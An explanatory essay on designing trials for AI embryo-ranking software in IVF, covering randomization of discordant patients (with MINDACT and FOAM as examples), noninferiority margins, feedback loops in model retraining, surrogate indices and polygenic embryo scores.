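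Suppose that a fraction d of patients are discordant and that the new method would raise the success rate of all patients by δ. The whole gain has to come from the discordant patients, so among them it is δ/d. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If a conventional trial needs N patients, then

patients to randomize = N × d²

patients to screen = N × d² / d = N × d.

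If the two rankings disagree for one third of patients (d = 1/3), researchers randomize one ninth as many patients as in a conventional trial and screen one third as many. A conventional trial would need about 12,800 patients to detect a 2.5-point gain. At the disagreement rate in the iDAScore trial (34.2%), researchers would screen about 4,400 patients and randomize about 1,500 of them.

The formula assumes that success rates vary about as much among discordant patients as among everyone else. It also assumes that running both methods doesn't change what either recommends, and that concordant patients would get the same care under both. Embryo ranking nearly meets these conditions, since scoring an image does nothing to the embryo. The embryologist should record a choice before seeing the score. If researchers also care about later transfers, they should count any difference in the order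 as a disagreement, even when the first choice is the same.

The best-known trial of this kind is MINDACT, which tested how to decide who needs chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer. Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues (2021) report its long-term results in *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer*. The trial enrolled 6,693 women in nine European countries and assessed each woman's risk twice. The clinical assessment used features such as the tumor's size and grade, and the genomic one used the activity of 70 genes in the tumor. Women were to have chemotherapy if both assessments showed high risk, and to go without it if both showed low risk. The assessments conflicted for 2,187 women (33%), and the trial randomized only these women to follow one or the other.

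| Conflicting results | Women randomized | Gain from chemotherapy after 8 years, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High clinical risk, low genomic risk | 1,497 | 2.6 (−0.5 to 5.7) |
| Low clinical risk, high genomic risk | 690 | 1.5 (−2.9 to 5.9) |

The gain is the rise in the share of women alive without a distant metastasis. On these figures, if doctors always followed the genomic result, the first group, 22% of all the women, would lose 2.6 points by going without chemotherapy, and the second, 10%, would gain 1.5 points by having it. Across all the women, that is a loss of about 0.4 points. Piccart and colleagues estimated the share for the whole population at 90.9% with the genomic assessment and 91.3% with the clinical one, the same difference. But 46% of the women at high clinical risk would avoid chemotherapy.

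MINDACT also shows why planners should measure disagreement before a trial starts. More women than expected had two low results, so the researchers had to raise the enrollment target from 6,000 to 6,600 during the trial.

A Dutch fertility trial called FOAM gives a better idea of the savings. It compared two ways of checking whether the fallopian tubes are open, an ultrasound scan with foam and an X-ray with dye. All 1,026 women had both tests, and the results conflicted for 143 (14%). The researchers randomized 105 of these women to treatment based on one test or the other. The live birth rate was 8 percentage points lower when doctors followed the ultrasound (interval −27 to 10). Across all the women, the estimated difference was −1.2 points (interval −3.4 to 1.5). The iDAScore trial had slightly more patients, but its interval for pregnancy was more than twice as wide as this last one.

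*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (Elzner, Pepić and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical follow-up to FOAM that needs 780 women whose two test results conflict. From the tests' published accuracy, Elzner and colleagues calculate that the results would conflict in at least 8.4% of women. At that rate, the trial would have to screen 9,286 women. At the 14% seen in FOAM, about 5,600 would be enough. They recommend checking such assumptions partway through a trial, without looking at which group is doing better.

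The iDAScore trial could still give a more precise answer. Its clinics didn't run the software on the control group's embryos, but if they kept the time-lapse videos, researchers could score those embryos now and identify the patients for whom the software would have chosen differently. If the disagreement rate were the same as in the AI group, they would find about 180 such patients to compare with the 179 in that group. The 95% interval for the overall difference would then extend about 3.5 points to either side instead of 6. The comparison would still be randomized, because neither the embryologist's choice nor the software's score depends on the patient's assigned group.

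*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that if only patients with conflicting assessments are randomized, staff will know about the conflict, which could affect how they treat the patient and make it harder to recruit people. To avoid this, Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, suggest randomizing everyone before testing, giving everyone both tests, and following up only those with conflicting results. With the right analysis this is just as precise, and in one example it needed just over a quarter as many participants as a conventional trial.

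Discordant patients may also differ from others. Two methods have more chances to disagree when a patient has ten blastocysts than when she has two, so the effect in discordant patients is weak evidence of what the model would do for someone with few embryos. The direction of a disagreement can also matter. Hot and colleagues point out that it may be wise to follow a new test when it turns a positive result into a negative one, but not when it turns a negative result into a positive one.

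### Margins and follow-up

A noninferiority margin should be a loss that patients would accept. In the iDAScore trial, the software saved about three minutes per patient, or roughly five hours per 100 patients. The 5-point margin allowed up to five fewer pregnancies per 100 first transfers. That is up to about one pregnancy lost for every hour of laboratory time saved, which patients seem very unlikely to accept.

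FOAM set a noninferiority margin of 2 points for live births, and the ultrasound was less painful for the women than the X-ray. They rated the pain at 3.1 out of 10 on average for the ultrasound and 5.4 for the X-ray. The trial did not show noninferiority, but this benefit to the women makes its margin much easier to defend.

If two methods are equally good and about half of patients succeed, a conventional trial needs around 19,600 patients for an 80% chance of demonstrating noninferiority with a 2-percentage-point margin. If the methods disagreed as often as in the iDAScore trial, randomizing only the patients for whom they chose different embryos would reduce this to about 2,300 out of 6,700 screened. That is still a large trial, but a group of big clinics could manage it.

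Researchers should then analyze everyone they randomized. MINDACT's main test was whether women at high clinical but low genomic risk did well without chemotherapy. After five years, 95.1% were alive without a distant metastasis, comfortably above the target, but this figure covers only 644 of the 748 women assigned to go without chemotherapy. Most of the other 104 had it anyway, and if they or their doctors had good reason to worry, leaving them out makes the result look better than it should.

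Among all the women randomized in this group, chemotherapy's estimated advantage also grew with longer follow-up, from 0.9 points after five years to 2.6 points after eight. Both intervals include zero, but the eight-year results are less reassuring about skipping chemotherapy, especially for women of 50 or younger, whose estimated benefit was 5 points.

### Keeping some choices random

Once a clinic follows a model, the model's picks become its next training data. In the earlier example, smooth and grainy embryos did equally well, but a model trained on discards rated the grainy ones half as likely to succeed. A clinic that follows this model will transfer grainy embryos mostly after a smooth one has failed. Patients who need a second transfer are less likely to succeed with any embryo, so the new labels will seem to confirm the model's mistake.

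Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, note that algorithms can change with the data they collect even when nobody is developing them. Gilboa and colleagues say that AIVF's model stays fixed after training. This postpones the problem until the company trains a new version on embryos chosen with the old one.

Random choices can break this loop. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year have one embryo of each type, and the clinic tosses a coin to decide which to transfer for 100 of them each year. After four years, about 200 patients will have received each type, and the difference in success rates will have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a model is wrong if it predicts a 25-point gap where none exists.

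If the gap were real, the coin tosses would mean about 12 fewer successful first transfers a year, though the difference would probably be clear after a year or two and the clinic could stop. Tossing a coin only between embryos with nearly equal scores would reduce that loss considerably, but it wouldn't correct this mistake, because the model doesn't give the two types similar scores. To find large errors, a clinic has to randomize some choices between embryos whose scores are far apart.

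### Software that changes faster than trials

Developers can reasonably object that such testing takes too long. The NICS-AI trial was due to start in April 2026, and its registration lists April 2030 for the main result and March 2032 for completion. By then the developers will probably have replaced the version being tested.

A network of clinics could remove most of the delay by running a permanent trial that randomized cases in which the rankings disagreed, because the ethical approval and data collection would already be in place for each new version. If 10,000 patients a year had at least two blastocysts, the network would need a little over five months to recruit enough patients to test for a 2.5-point difference, then about nine months for the last births.

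Embryologists who see the software's scores for some patients may learn from them and choose differently for the others, which will shrink the measured difference between the two groups even if the software helps. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes starting and stopping the assistance at different times for different decision-makers. This design needs more decision-makers than giving half of them the software throughout, so the simpler design may be better when there are few. In an embryo trial, it may be enough to hide the scores and let a computer reveal only which embryo to transfer.

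In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes to a device and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

Before releasing an update to an embryo-ranking system, the company should run the updated version and the version tested in the trial on stored images, and count how often their first choices differ. If the first choice changes for 4% of patients, even a 20-percentage-point loss among them would lower the overall success rate by only 0.8 points, so the old trial would remain good evidence. If it changes for 20%, the company should randomize the patients for whom the versions choose different embryos to one version or the other. Each update should be compared with the version tested in the trial, because otherwise ten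 small updates could add up to a very different product without triggering a new test.

An update plan that required only an equally good AUC on past transfers would be much weaker, because two versions with the same AUC can rank the embryos in many cohorts differently.

### Estimating a late outcome from several early ones

Researchers can also shorten a trial by predicting its final outcome from several early measures. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a popular method for this, the surrogate index. Researchers fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early measures, using older data that include both. They then apply the model to each participant in the new trial and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

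Suppose in a clinic's past records, 90% of pregnancies with normal growth on an early scan led to a birth, compared with 50% of those with slow growth. A new method of choosing embryos then gives these results.

| Per 100 patients | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies with normal growth | 40 | 40 |
| Pregnancies with slow growth | 10 | 15 |
| All pregnancies | 50 | 55 |
| Predicted births | 41 | 43.5 |

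The new method looks 5 points better when judged by pregnancies alone. If researchers assumed that 82% of the extra pregnancies would lead to a birth, as with the old method, they would expect about 4 more births. The index predicts 2.5, because all the extra pregnancies are of the kind less likely to lead to a birth.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. The first is that the two groups in the trial differ only in their treatment, which randomization ensures. The second is Prentice's criterion, applied to the whole set of early measures together with patients' characteristics at the start. The third is that the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the older data and the new trial. In the example, this would fail if slow-growing pregnancies under the new method miscarried more often than those in the clinic's records.

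Adding more early measures makes the second assumption more plausible, but it may not be enough. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index can overestimate an effect when something unmeasured influences both the early and the late results. For example, healthier patients may have both better early scans and more births. Part of the link between scans and births would then come from the patients' health, so the index would overestimate the births produced by a method that improved only the scans.

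Businesses have tested the index more than medicine has. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to decide which customers should receive an offer. After the first month, the index's estimates of the offer's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing customers by their short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

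Sigerson and colleagues describe what 26 experts, mostly from large online platforms, have learned about predicting long-term effects. The experts agreed that short and long experiments seldom give opposite results. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months. But the exceptions include changes to content quality, which matter a great deal for ranking. When Facebook removed some quality rules from its feed for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

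The experts also warned that an index may work only for the kind of change it was built on. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and day 60. The company could raise day 7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, without raising day 60 activity. Likewise, an index built from older fertility treatments might not work for an embryo model trained on heartbeats.

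Confidence intervals from an index are often much narrower than those from the real outcome, but they don't account for the chance that the index's assumptions are wrong. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an index without running at least some long experiments. In IVF, births are only months away, so it makes more sense to wait for them than to use an index. An index might be more useful for predicting children's health at age five or ten, if a few trials follow the children long enough to check it.

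### Polygenic embryo scores

Even ten years is far too short to test some embryo rankings. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait or the risk of a disease, and companies now sell such scores for embryos. Many of these diseases appear in middle age or later, so a trial that began in 2027 would have to run until 2087 to count heart attacks up to age 60.

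The best available substitute is a within-family test. Researchers take adult siblings whose health is already known and check whether the sibling with the higher score is more likely to have the disease. Siblings have the same parents, as do the embryos in a cohort, so the test removes differences in ancestry and much of the difference in upbringing. Like age in image-based models, those differences can make a score look accurate across a population when it is much less useful for choosing among one couple's embryos.

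A within-family test can also show how large the benefit might be. Full siblings differ less than strangers, with about half the variance in their scores. If ρ is the correlation between score and trait in the population, σ is the trait's standard deviation and m is the expected maximum from the best-of-n formula, the expected gain over a random choice is

gain = ρ × σ × m / √2.

This assumes that the score predicts as well within families as between them, which the sibling test checks. With a correlation of 0.3 and five embryos, the gain is 0.3 × 1.16 / 1.41, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. But some embryos won't lead to a birth. If the clinic transfers them in order of score until a child is born, that child comes from the highest-scoring viable embryo. If only two of the five are viable, m falls from 1.16 to 0.56 and the gain falls to about an eighth of a standard deviation.

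Even a good result in siblings would leave a lot unknown. The adults in these studies grew up decades ago, and changes in diet or medicine may have altered which variants matter. Their DNA usually comes from blood or saliva, while an embryo's score depends on a few cells. A variant that lowers the risk of one disease may raise the risk of another that the researchers didn't examine. Scores also tend to be less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original research participants.

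Researchers can resolve some of these doubts without waiting sixty years. A company can compare the score from an embryo's cells with the score from the baby's DNA after birth, which would test how accurately it measured the embryo's score, but not how well the score predicts final outcomes. A randomized trial could measure how many more transfers fail when clinics rank embryos by polygenic score instead of viability. If the score is unrelated to viability, ranking by it is no better than chance at picking an embryo that will implant. In the earlier example of a patient with two embryos, that would lower the success rate of the first transfer from 50% to 45%.
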